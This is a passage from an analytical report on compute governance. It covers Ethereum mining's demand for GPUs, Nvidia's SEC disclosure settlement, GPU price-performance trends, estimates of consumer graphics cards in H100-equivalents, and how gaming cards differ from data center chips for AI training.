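Ether rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to more than $4,000 in May 2021. Miners took in $2.4 billion that month, their highest monthly total, according to The Block's *Ethereum miners reach $1.29 billion in revenues in March* (2022). This time they were competing for graphics cards with people stuck at home because of the pandemic, during a worldwide chip shortage. Resellers used automated programs to buy cards as soon as they went on sale online.

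Estimates of the miners' share vary even more than for the first boom. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie estimates that miners and speculators bought about a quarter of shipments in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards worth $500 million. He warned that the shortage had made his method less precise than in 2017. *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Bitpro Consulting's estimate that miners spent $15 billion on GPUs over about 18 months, taking perhaps 10 percent of the supply of separate graphics chips. Bitpro buys and refurbishes mining hardware, so it knew the trade well but had a commercial interest in it.

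Six quarters at Peddie's rate would come to $3 billion, a fifth of Bitpro's figure. Part of the gap exists because Peddie measured an early stage of the boom. Bitpro's numbers are also hard to reconcile with average prices. The average graphics card cost $1,056 in 2021, about three times the 2019 average, according to TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in the last two years*. At that price, $15 billion would buy 14 million cards, but 10 percent of 18 months' supply was only about 7 million. The two figures agree if miners paid around $2,000 a card, which is high even for 2021.

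The network's total speed gives a rough check on how many cards miners bought. When it peaked in 2022, Ethereum miners were making about a quadrillion guesses per second, which would take about 10 million RTX 3080s. Many of their cards were older and slower, so they probably used more than 10 million, but some of those were left over from the first boom. Miners most likely bought between several million and 15 million cards in the second boom.

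Wccftech reported that ether peaked above $4,800 in November 2021 and had fallen to $960 by the following summer, when graphics card prices were back to normal. Nvidia had too many chips again, and in the quarter to July 2022 it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for inventory.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system called proof of stake. Participants now lock up ether as a deposit, and the software picks one of them at random to add the next batch of payments. This takes very little computing, so Ethereum no longer needed GPUs. Miners could switch to smaller currencies, but those paid far too little to support so many cards, and most GPU mining soon became unprofitable.

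### What Nvidia told investors

During the first boom, investors wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth depended on miners, who might stop buying at any time. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 52 percent year over year in the second quarter of fiscal 2018, which ended in July 2017, and 25 percent in the third quarter, which ended in October.

In May 2017 Nvidia launched a separate processor for miners, partly to keep them from buying up gamers' cards. It reported those sales under equipment manufacturers rather than gaming. When an analyst asked in August whether cryptocurrency explained the quarter's strong results, Huang said sales of the mining processor were about $150 million and that it served "the large majority" of miners' demand. He added that small miners still bought GeForce cards "here and there". *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026),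 from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the exchange.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, later found that Nvidia had known more than it disclosed. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were driving much of the demand for gaming cards, and other employees' estimates had shown mining to be a significant factor in gaming growth. Nvidia left mining's effect on gaming out of both quarterly reports and first disclosed it in its annual report of February 2018. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), the omission was more misleading because the same reports did mention mining under equipment manufacturers, so readers could easily conclude that it had little effect on gaming.

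US rules required Nvidia to explain large changes in its results and to identify income that might not last. In May 2022 the company agreed, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to pay $5.5 million and to refrain from further violations (SEC, 2022). The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors, because the provisions it used require only negligence.

In a separate lawsuit, shareholders alleged that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's mining revenue had come from GeForce cards recorded as gaming sales. In November 2026 they signed a $290 million settlement with Nvidia and asked the court to approve it, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a case history by the investors' law firm, BLB&G. Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and its insurers are paying most of the money, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle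 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026).

Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners. It sorted its revenue by the use each product was designed and marketed for, so a GeForce card counted as gaming whether the buyer played games, mined ether or trained a neural network. This matters for compute governance because a regulator relying on the published accounts in 2017 would have mistaken mining demand for gaming demand, as investors did.

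A regulator with the power to demand Nvidia's internal estimates would have done better, though it still couldn't have located any of the cards. Nvidia could make those estimates only because miners bought so many cards that sales staff noticed. Someone who bought 5,000 gaming cards for AI could easily go unnoticed in sales totals, since that is less than 1 percent of the number Peddie thinks miners and speculators bought in one quarter of 2021.

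### Did miners pay for new chips?

Sales to miners probably added significantly to Nvidia's profits in the first boom. If RBC's estimate of $1.95 billion in sales is right, and Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of about 60 percent on them, they produced nearly $1.2 billion in gross profit. By comparison, Nvidia spent about $2.9 billion on research and development in the 18 months to July 2018. By Peddie's figures, the contribution was far smaller, and more of the benefit went to AMD, which had less money to spend on research.

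Nvidia's research budget did not rise and fall with mining demand. Research spending grew 19 percent in fiscal 2020, when gaming revenue fell 12 percent, and 39 percent in fiscal 2023, when gaming revenue fell 27 percent. The company planned its chips around games and, increasingly, data centers. It treated miners as an unreliable source of extra sales, and in 2021 it limited the mining speed of many new gaming cards.

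In the second boom, much of the miners' money never reached the chip companies. Peddie found that the surge in prices benefited shops, other sellers and, most of all, speculators, rather than Nvidia or AMD. An RTX 3080 bought for $1,661 cost $962 more than its launch price. Factories were already struggling to meet demand, so miners often bought cards that gamers would otherwise have bought. Mining mostly changed who got the cards and how much they paid, although it also added to chip companies' profits in 2017 and 2018.

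### From mining to AI hosting

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined ether on GPUs. After the 2018 crash, its founders bought hardware from miners who were quitting, and in 2019 they renamed the company and began renting out computing power. It later filled its data centers with Nvidia's AI chips. The Energy Mag (2026) reports that CoreWeave spent $14.12 billion on property and equipment, including some software, in the first half of 2026, compared with $10.31 billion in all of 2025. Its spending in those six months was almost as much as Bitpro estimates all Ethereum miners spent on GPUs over 18 months.

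Bitcoin miners' dedicated chips are useless for AI, but the miners had large sites with electricity connections that a new data center might wait years to get. In June 2024 the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to host CoreWeave's equipment for 12 years, in a deal worth more than $3.5 billion for 200 megawatts. By early August CoreWeave had taken up options on another 182 megawatts, according to the investment firm VanEck's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue*. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, the combined 382 megawatts could power about 300,000 of them, before allowing for cooling. TeraWulf and Applied Digital, which The Energy Mag counts among miners and former miners, each spent about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

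A regulator could easily find these companies, because they run large sites and publish accounts. The gaming cards are harder to trace, because many miners sold theirs on sites such as eBay when mining became unprofitable, and nobody counted the sales. Most cards from the first boom are of little use for today's AI because they have little memory and no tensor cores. The RTX 30 cards of the second boom have tensor cores, and the RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold 12 billion 16-bit weights. A card that mined ether in 2021 may now be running a language model in someone's home, and Nvidia would have no record of the resale.

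## Price-performance gains and the number of capable cards in private hands

An old mining card matters to compute governance only if it is fast enough for useful AI work, which is more likely if the card is newer. Price-performance, a chip's calculating speed per dollar of purchase price, rose steadily for most of the past two decades. But in 2026 the price of the fastest gaming card rose so much that buyers got less performance per dollar than a year earlier.

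### The record from 2006 to 2021

The fullest historical record of GPU price-performance comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing. In 2022 it merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It excluded earlier chips because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and their speeds may not be comparable. For each GPU it divided peak speed on 32-bit numbers by price, then fitted a trend line to the results that assumes a constant percentage growth rate.

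| Group | GPUs | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| GPUs used in AI research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |

Price-performance improved 33 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 68 times as much speed at the end of the 15 years as at the start.

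The price-performance of GPUs used in AI research seems to have improved faster than that of GPUs overall, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The data include only 26 of these GPUs, so their doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which contains the whole range estimated for all GPUs. Epoch also found that the older GPUs in the research group offered average price-performance for their time, while the newest were among the best. The trend therefore overstates hardware progress, because it also reflects laboratories' growing willingness to spend money on better equipment. Epoch concluded that about 2.5 years was the more reliable estimate.

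Earlier estimates varied widely. One study from 2018 put the doubling time at 1.5 years and another from 2019 put it at 4.4 years, both for 32-bit speed. The 2019 study also found 1.8 years for a type of 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch suspected that this came from fitting a trend to only nine data points. Huang had claimed that GPU performance improved 25-fold every five years, which means doubling every 13 months, but Epoch found nothing close to that across the whole market.

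### Faster growth since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI published a second measurement, covering AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. The average dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. By the end of 2025 it bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, up from 0.56 trillion in early 2023. TPP uses the same unit, which multiplies each operation by the bit length of its numbers.

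The two Epoch results measure different things, so the rise from 33 to 49 percent is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The 2022 study gave every GPU equal weight regardless of sales. The 2026 study covers 24 AI chips and weights each by the money spent on it, so the average moves when buyers switch to a newer product. That average grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. Because the three-year record includes one large jump, it is a poor guide to growth over the next three years.

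Some of the prices are also lower than an outside buyer would pay. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and Epoch prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit included in a sale price.

A separate study by Del Sozzo and colleagues covered a much longer period but only Nvidia's data center line. They collected specifications for 102 GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year and 32-bit speed per dollar 31 percent. At that rate, 32-bit speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, almost exactly what Epoch found for the market as a whole. They left about a third of the GPUs out of these calculations because Nvidia seldom publishes data center prices and they couldn't find reliable ones elsewhere.

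They also found that launch prices rose almost 15 percent a year, so a 62 percent annual gain in 16-bit speed was only a 41 percent gain per dollar. Memory capacity per dollar grew only 9 percent a year, and memory bandwidth per dollar grew about 8 percent, doubling in roughly nine years.

### Where the gains came from

Smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more cores into the same area of silicon, and they use less energy per calculation. Nvidia's data center chips have moved from a 90-nanometre production process to TSMC's custom 4-nanometre class. The chips have also grown, and Nvidia now joins two large pieces of silicon into a single GPU, which increases both speed and cost.

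Shorter number formats let a chip do more arithmetic with the same circuitry. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four, and a chip saves circuitry in much the same way. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats followed.

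Matrix units reduce overhead by doing dozens of multiply-accumulates each time they fetch an instruction and its inputs, while an ordinary core has to fetch for every one. Nvidia brought such units, called tensor cores, to data center chips in 2017 and to gaming cards in 2018.

Nvidia's 2024 claim of a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years mixes these sources together. It compares 19 trillion operations per second on the P100, using 16-bit numbers, with 20,000 trillion on the B200, using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the shorter format for a factor of four, which leaves a factor of about 130 for matrix units, smaller transistors and the B200's second piece of silicon. Epoch's figure of 49 percent a year avoids this problem because Epoch measured performance in TPP.

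Gaming demand can explain only part of the improvement. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a dollar bought about 470 times as much 16-bit speed in 2025 as in 2007. They attribute roughly a tenfold gain in speed to 16-bit hardware and the first tensor cores combined. Nvidia developed both with AI in mind, and gaming cards got them later. Epoch found 20 GPUs listed as about 60 times slower at 16 bits than at 32, and excluded their 16-bit figures as possible errors. Some of those figures were probably right. Nvidia's GeForce 10 gaming cards of 2016 ran 16-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed, since games of the time didn't need it.

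Removing that factor of ten leaves a 47-fold gain. This is a generous upper limit on gaming's contribution, because later tensor cores did even more work per clock cycle and because other buyers also paid for smaller transistors. Phone makers, especially Apple, have usually been the first large customers for each new TSMC manufacturing process.

CPU price-performance has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, a doubling time of 2.32 years, according to an AI Impacts estimate cited by Epoch. GPUs improved at about the same pace. The comparison slightly disfavors GPUs, since the CPU record includes decades when each generation of transistors also ran much faster than the last. Even so, gamers don't seem to have made computing in general improve faster. They paid for a parallel design that was well ahead on this kind of arithmetic, and for enough new versions to keep pace with the rest of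 computing.

### The price of a fast card

Nvidia's fastest gaming card is the RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of about 6,700. At list price, that is 3.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

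Few people can buy an RTX 5090 at list price now. By October 2026 the card usually cost more than $7,000, and at least one special edition sold for $11,229, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026). At $7,000 it gives less than 1 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

| Chip and price | Trillion bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|
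| Google TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 3.6 |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB300, late 2025 | 1.4 |
| Average AI chip bought in late 2025 | 1.4 |
| RTX 5090 at $7,000 | 0.96 |
| H100 at $26,000 | 0.61 |

At about $4,800, the RTX 5090 matches the late-2025 average for AI chips in peak speed per dollar. Below that price, the gaming card is the cheaper source of peak speed. Above it, a company that can buy current data center chips has no price reason to buy gaming cards, especially since peak speed overstates what a gaming card contributes to training. Even at $7,000, the RTX 5090 delivers more peak speed per dollar than the H100, an older data center chip.

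These figures compare the card or module alone. A data center module needs an expensive server around it, while a gaming card fits in an ordinary PC. TechSpot found that a complete PC with an RTX 5090 was often cheaper than the card by itself, so a patient buyer can pay somewhat less than $7,000. None of the measures includes electricity or cooling. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) states the same limit for its version of Epoch's data.

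The cost of a fixed amount of computing has fallen over decades, but for this card it more than tripled in under two years because AI companies were competing for the same memory and factory capacity. The 3.5-fold price rise cancels about four and a half years of price-performance gains at the historical rate. People working on compute governance often assume that this cost falls every year.

Cheaper cards have been affected too. Shipments fell 9.9 percent to 11.2 million cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). They normally rise in that quarter, by a ten-year average of 13.6 percent (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). Peddie blames memory and component costs, and buyers who had already upgraded to beat the price rises. His firm expects annual shipments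 to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. If that is right, owners will keep their cards longer and the stock will improve more slowly than in the past.

### How many cards there are

Nobody has counted the gaming cards in use, but we can roughly estimate the total from shipments and the mix of models from a survey of PC gamers.

Jon Peddie Research's forecasts of the number of cards in use have changed a lot. In late 2024 it expected 119 million by 2028, as GFreeman reported in *JPR* on the hardware site TechPowerUp. A year later Jon Peddie Research (2025) expected 152 million by 2029, and in its next quarterly report it raised that to 172 million, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. For today, 150 million is a reasonable middle value. If manufacturers shipped an average of 10 million cards a quarter from the start of 2021, they would have shipped 230 million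 by September 2026, and 150 million in use would be about two-thirds of those.

The best source for the mix of card models is the monthly hardware survey on Steam, the online shop where most PC gamers buy their games. In November 2026 the most common card was the RTX 5070, in 3.68 percent of the PCs surveyed, followed by the five-year-old RTX 3060 at 3.57 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The RTX 5070's share was 2.23 percent a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* (2025). If the stock is 150 million, there are about 5.5 million RTX 5070s, or one in 13 of the roughly 70 million cards that manufacturers shipped from April 2025 to September 2026, which is a believable share for the best-selling model.

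The survey's memory figures are less trustworthy. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the November results, gives 35.01 percent of PCs with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 20.81 percent with 12, 17.07 percent with 16 and 2.32 percent with 24. In a single month, the shares for 8 and 12 gigabytes each rose by about 8 points and the share for 16 fell by more than 9. The list of card models hardly changed, so these shifts did not come from millions of people replacing their cards. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how the software detects memory.

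November's figures may be more accurate than those of the months before. In July, PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) reported that 25.9 percent of PCs had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, just ahead of the share with 8 gigabytes. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, raised the possibility of a data anomaly at the time. The shares of individual cards support this. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) gives July shares of 1.78 percent for the RTX 5070 Ti, 2.40 percent for the RTX 5060 Ti and 2.36 percent for the RTX 4060 Ti. Adding AMD's most popular card, the RX 9070 XT, brings the total to only about 8 percent, and many owners of the RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 4060 Ti bought a version with 8 gigabytes. Club386 also noted a rise in PCs with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory. No gaming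 card has that much, so the survey was probably counting ordinary system memory in some machines.

### From cards to H100-equivalents

Turning these shares into computing power takes several assumptions:

- There are 150 million cards in use, and their mix matches the Steam survey. In fact the survey covers only users who agree to take part. It includes laptops, which the shipment figures leave out, and PCs with no separate card at all.
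- Every card of a given memory size has the same typical TPP. Published specifications give about 820 for an RTX 3060, 2,000 for an RTX 5070, 2,800 for an RTX 5070 Ti and 5,300 for an RTX 4090. The values in the table are rounded guesses at the average, allowing for older cards without matrix units.
- The RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, is in half a percent of PCs. This is a guess.
- Cards with other amounts of memory count for nothing. Most of them are old or have less than 8 gigabytes, although some, such as the 10-gigabyte RTX 3080, are still quite fast.

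An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so a card with a TPP of 1,600 counts as roughly a tenth of an H100. The weights column shows how many 16-bit weights would fill each card's memory. If each weight were stored in 4 bits, four times as many would fit.

| Memory | Share of PCs | Cards (millions) | Typical TPP | 16-bit weights (billions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 52.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 3.3 |
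| 12 GB | 20.8% | 31.2 | 1,600 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 25.6 | 2,500 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 3.5 | 3,500 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 32 GB | 0.5% (assumed) | 0.8 | 6,700 | 16 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **75.7%** | **113.6** | | | **11.6** |

The total is about 12 million H100-equivalents. The odd swing in the memory figures barely changes it, because October's mix gives about the same total. The number of cards and their typical speeds matter more. With a stock of 120 to 170 million cards and speeds up to a quarter lower or higher, the total ranges from 7 to 16 million.

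Most of this computing power is in cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory. About 4 million cards have at least 24 gigabytes, which people who run large language models at home tend to want, and these total only 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch's figures imply that about 22 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were sold from 2023 to 2025. This estimate comes from multiplying the spending on each chip by its relative performance per dollar, then dividing by the H100's 2025 price of $26,000. On paper, the gaming cards in use in late 2026 have about half the computing power of the AI chips sold in those three years. The sales total includes some chips bought late in 2025 that were not yet running at the end of the year.

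The AI total has grown a lot since then, with companies buying about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If sales had held at that level, the total would have reached 38 million by the end of September 2026, more than three times the estimate for gaming cards. Even if every gaming card shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had been as fast as an RTX 5070, together they would have added only 1.4 million H100-equivalents, too few to keep up with AI chip sales.

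When the first chip controls took effect, gamers' hardware made up a large part of the world's capacity for AI arithmetic. AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2023 amounted to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Matching that would take 2.6 million RTX 3060s, and manufacturers now ship more graphics cards than that in a month. Gamers' share of the total is now shrinking, though the absolute capacity of their hardware is larger than ever.

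### What one buyer could gather

The 12 million H100-equivalents belong to tens of millions of people, who mostly bought their cards to play games and would want to use them for that in the evening. For compute governance, it is more useful to know how much of this hardware one company, government or criminal group could gain control of.

The table shows what it would take to reach the three sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten use for hidden data centers. It assumes that an RTX 5090 costs $7,000 and runs at its rated 575 watts, and that an RTX 3060 runs at 170 watts. Cooling and the PCs to hold the cards would add to the cost and power.

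| H100-equivalents | RTX 5090s | Cost | Power | RTX 3060s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 | $1.7 million | 0.14 MW | 1,930 | 0.33 MW |
| 1,000 | 2,360 | $17 million | 1.4 MW | 19,300 | 3.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 23,600 | $165 million | 14 MW | 193,000 | 33 MW |

A small company could afford the cards in the first row and fit them in a few rooms. A well-funded start-up or a modest government programme could afford those in the middle row. Even 23,600 cards are 0.2 percent of one quarter's shipments, but they could be around 3 percent of all RTX 5090s. Anyone buying that many in a hurry would push up the price, and sellers would notice.

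Old cards are poorly suited to building large clusters. An RTX 3060 is cheap second-hand, but 19 of them are needed to match one H100's peak speed, and together they draw almost five times as much electricity. A site with 193,000 RTX 3060s would have half the computing power of the 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues call easy to detect, and would use more electricity. The older half of the consumer stock therefore adds much less to the computing power one buyer could gather than to the total in private hands.

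Ethereum mining is the best evidence of how much of their own hardware strangers will pool. Matching the network's peak hash rate in 2022 would take roughly 10 million RTX 3080s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), those cards equal about 1.2 million H100s, or a tenth of today's estimated stock of H100-equivalents. But mining paid owners to join, and each card could work independently. An AI developer who wanted to use the same cards would have to offer owners more than their other uses of the cards were worth to them, and find a way to split the work across home internet connections.

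High prices now also discourage accumulating new cards. At late-2025 prices, Nvidia GB300s equivalent to 1,000 H100s cost about $11 million. RTX 5090s with the same peak speed would have cost under $5 million at list price, but cost about $17 million at $7,000 a card. At that price, the most likely bulk buyers are those who can't get data center chips or don't want a supplier to know they have them.

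## How a gaming card differs from a data center chip

Training a large model takes a lot of memory and fast links between chips, and gaming cards are weak on both. They look like a fair substitute for data center chips on speed per dollar, at least when shops sell them near list price.

The table compares the RTX 5090 with the B300, a data center chip from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra line. Speeds are peak rates, in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The gaming card's figures come from Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX 50 series. Nvidia lists most B300 specifications for a board of eight chips, so the table shows one-eighth of those figures. The B300's power figure and rental prices come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

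| | RTX 5090 | B300 | B300 relative to RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 1,676 | 13,500 | 8.1 times |
| 8-bit speed | 419 | 4,500 | 10.7 times |
| 16-bit speed | 209.5 | 2,250 | 10.7 times |
| 8-bit speed, whole numbers | 838 | about 190 | 0.2 times |
| 32-bit speed, ordinary cores | 105 | 75 | 0.7 times |
| 64-bit speed | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.8 times |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4.5 times |
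| Memory error correction | No option to turn it on | Yes | |
| Link to other GPUs (both directions) | 128 GB/s, standard slot | 1,800 GB/s, NVLink | 14 times |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 1,200 W | 2.1 times |
| Form | Card with its own fans, fits a PC | Module on an eight-chip server board | |
| Price | $1,999 list, over $7,000 in October 2026 | About $40,000, or $2.26 to $3.00 an hour to rent | |

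The $40,000 price is a rough estimate. In late 2025, a dollar spent on the closely related GB300 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, which implies about that price if that figure refers to 4-bit speed.

The RTX 5090 is faster than the B300 in three rows of the table, none of which matters much for large models. In two of them, Nvidia made the B300 much slower than its predecessor, the B200, which was 24 times as fast on 8-bit whole numbers and about 30 times as fast on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. But the B200 was a third slower than the B300 at 4-bit arithmetic.

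### Differences in the hardware

The B300 has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that a factory can print. The RTX 5090's chip is a single piece with 92 billion, some of which are used only for graphics tasks, such as tracing rays of light and applying surface textures.

The two chips also use different kinds of memory. The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines to its memory, each carrying 28 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second. The B300's lines are much slower, but it has 8,192 of them. An ordinary circuit board can't carry that many lines, so the memory has to sit in stacks right beside the processor, on a shared base. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this high-bandwidth memory costs more than the graphics memory on gaming cards.

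An RTX 5090 is easier to install than a B300, since it plugs into a PC and cools itself with its own fans. In a server, its bulk and fans are a nuisance. The B300 has no fans and depends on a server built around it.

### Differences Nvidia chose

Nvidia also sells the RTX 5090's chip in a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000. According to heise online's *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell*, the workstation card is up to 19 percent faster on paper. That is about right for ordinary arithmetic, but Nvidia's specifications list 503.8 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second for the workstation card, 2.4 times the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion. The workstation card has 11 percent more cores and a 9 percent higher clock speed, which explain a factor of 1.2 and leave a factor of exactly two.

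Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card runs at 419 trillion operations per second when it keeps the running total of its 16-bit multiplications in 16 bits, and at half that speed when it keeps the total in 32 bits. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, runs at the same speed with both. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 gaming cards have the same restriction as the 5090, and the matching workstation cards don't. The restriction slows AI training, which adds up thousands of small products. A 16-bit total can lose small additions to rounding. In a common 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 leaves the total unchanged because the next number the format can store is 2,050. Developers therefore normally keep the total in 32 bits.

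TPP does not account for the bit length of the running total, so it rates a gaming card as if the restriction didn't exist. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100 by TPP but delivers only 0.21 of an H100's performance in 16-bit training. For such training, the estimated 12 million H100-equivalents in gaming cards amount to about 6 million.

Memory size is partly a choice too. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes on the same chip as the RTX 5090, with the same bandwidth, though the extra memory costs money. It also has error correction, which repairs stored bits that have flipped. Such errors are rare, but in a 16-bit format that developers often use for training, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.8 into a number with 39 digits. RTX 4090 owners could turn on a form of error correction in the driver, but Notebookcheck found that option missing on the RTX 5090.

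Owners could join two RTX 3090s with NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Nvidia dropped NVLink from the RTX 4090 in 2022. Huang told reporters that Nvidia needed the space on the chip for AI processing, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*. He and Nvidia also claimed that PCIe 5.0, the fifth generation of the standard slot, would be fast enough without NVLink. But the RTX 4090 shipped with PCIe 4.0, which is half as fast, and Nvidia's top gaming card didn't get PCIe 5.0 until the RTX 5090.

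Huang's explanation is plausible, because few games still used two cards. The Tom's Hardware article *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* describes a board with an empty space for the connector, but the chip did not support the link. Nvidia's workstation card with the same chip therefore lacked NVLink too. If Nvidia had only wanted to push AI users from gaming cards to workstation cards, it could have kept the link on the more expensive product. Whatever the reason, dropping NVLink widened the gap with data center chips.

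### The driver license

A gaming card needs Nvidia's driver to run CUDA programs, and the driver comes with a license. The February 2025 license does not allow "datacenter deployment" of GeForce software or use of the driver for commercial hosting, such as renting out a GeForce card by the hour.

Nvidia introduced the data center ban around the end of 2017, during the first mining boom, but made an exception for mining. An older license that Nvidia still posts on a regional website includes the words "blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". Concern about lost sales can explain the exception, because a miner with a warehouse full of GeForce cards would never have bought data center chips, while an AI company might have. Concern about wear can't explain it, because miners ran their cards day and night. The 2025 version has no exception for mining, which had mostly moved away from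 GPUs by then.

Nvidia's ban on data center use is hard to enforce against anyone determined to ignore it. It covers only the software, and the license doesn't define a data center. A company can legally put gaming cards in its employees' desktop PCs and train models on them. If a customer breaks the terms, the license ends automatically and the customer must destroy the software. Nvidia can also ask for information to check compliance, but someone hiding a cluster from a government is unlikely to provide it.

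The ban probably works best on large Western companies, which have lawyers and want technical support. They can buy a server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which has the full 96 gigabytes of memory and error correction.

### Why Nvidia limits its own cards

At list price, eight RTX 5090s cost $16,000 and together match the peak 4-bit speed of a B300, which costs about $40,000. If the cards were equally useful, data center customers would buy them instead, and Nvidia would lose more than half of its revenue from those sales. Nvidia could prevent this by charging gamers far more, but then it would sell fewer gaming cards. Instead, it uses product segmentation, selling related chips at different prices and limiting the cheaper ones in ways that hamper AI companies but barely affect gamers.

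*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank IAPS, describes the same incentive. It estimates that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It also forecasts a large Chinese stockpile of gaming cards.

That estimate predates the price rises of 2026. At $7,000 each, eight RTX 5090s cost $56,000, and a dollar spent on them buys about half as much 16-bit training speed as a dollar spent on a $40,000 B300. The price of one card would also rent a B300 for more than three months at $3.00 an hour. For now, high prices do more than the license to discourage data center customers from buying gaming cards.

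### A model with 70 billion parameters

A parameter is one of a model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. To run a model, a chip needs only the parameters, at two bytes each in 16-bit form. Training needs much more. In a common method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for the latest adjustment to it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that tiny adjustments don't get lost
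- 8 bytes for two running averages of past adjustments, which help set the size of the next one

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory. Holding that much would take 35 RTX 5090s or four B300s, not counting the space for intermediate results.

The 35 cards could divide the model by layers, with each card running its own layers and passing the result to the next. In a typical model of this size, each card would pass on about 8,200 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, for every token (a word or piece of a word), which a PC's slots can easily handle.

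Training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 35 gaming cards would take about 90 years. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 30 percent of their peak speed, the cards would perform 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

To finish in 11 months, a developer would need to train about 100 copies of the model side by side on 3,500 cards. The cards would cost $24.5 million, at $7,000 each, and would draw 2 megawatts. About 330 B300s could do the same work, and they would cost roughly $13 million and draw roughly 0.4 megawatts.

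The copies also have to stay identical, so they must combine their adjustments after each round. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments from each copy total 140 gigabytes. The table shows how long it takes to send that amount once over a single link. Nvidia gives link speeds for both directions combined, so the table uses half the stated speed.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send 140 GB |
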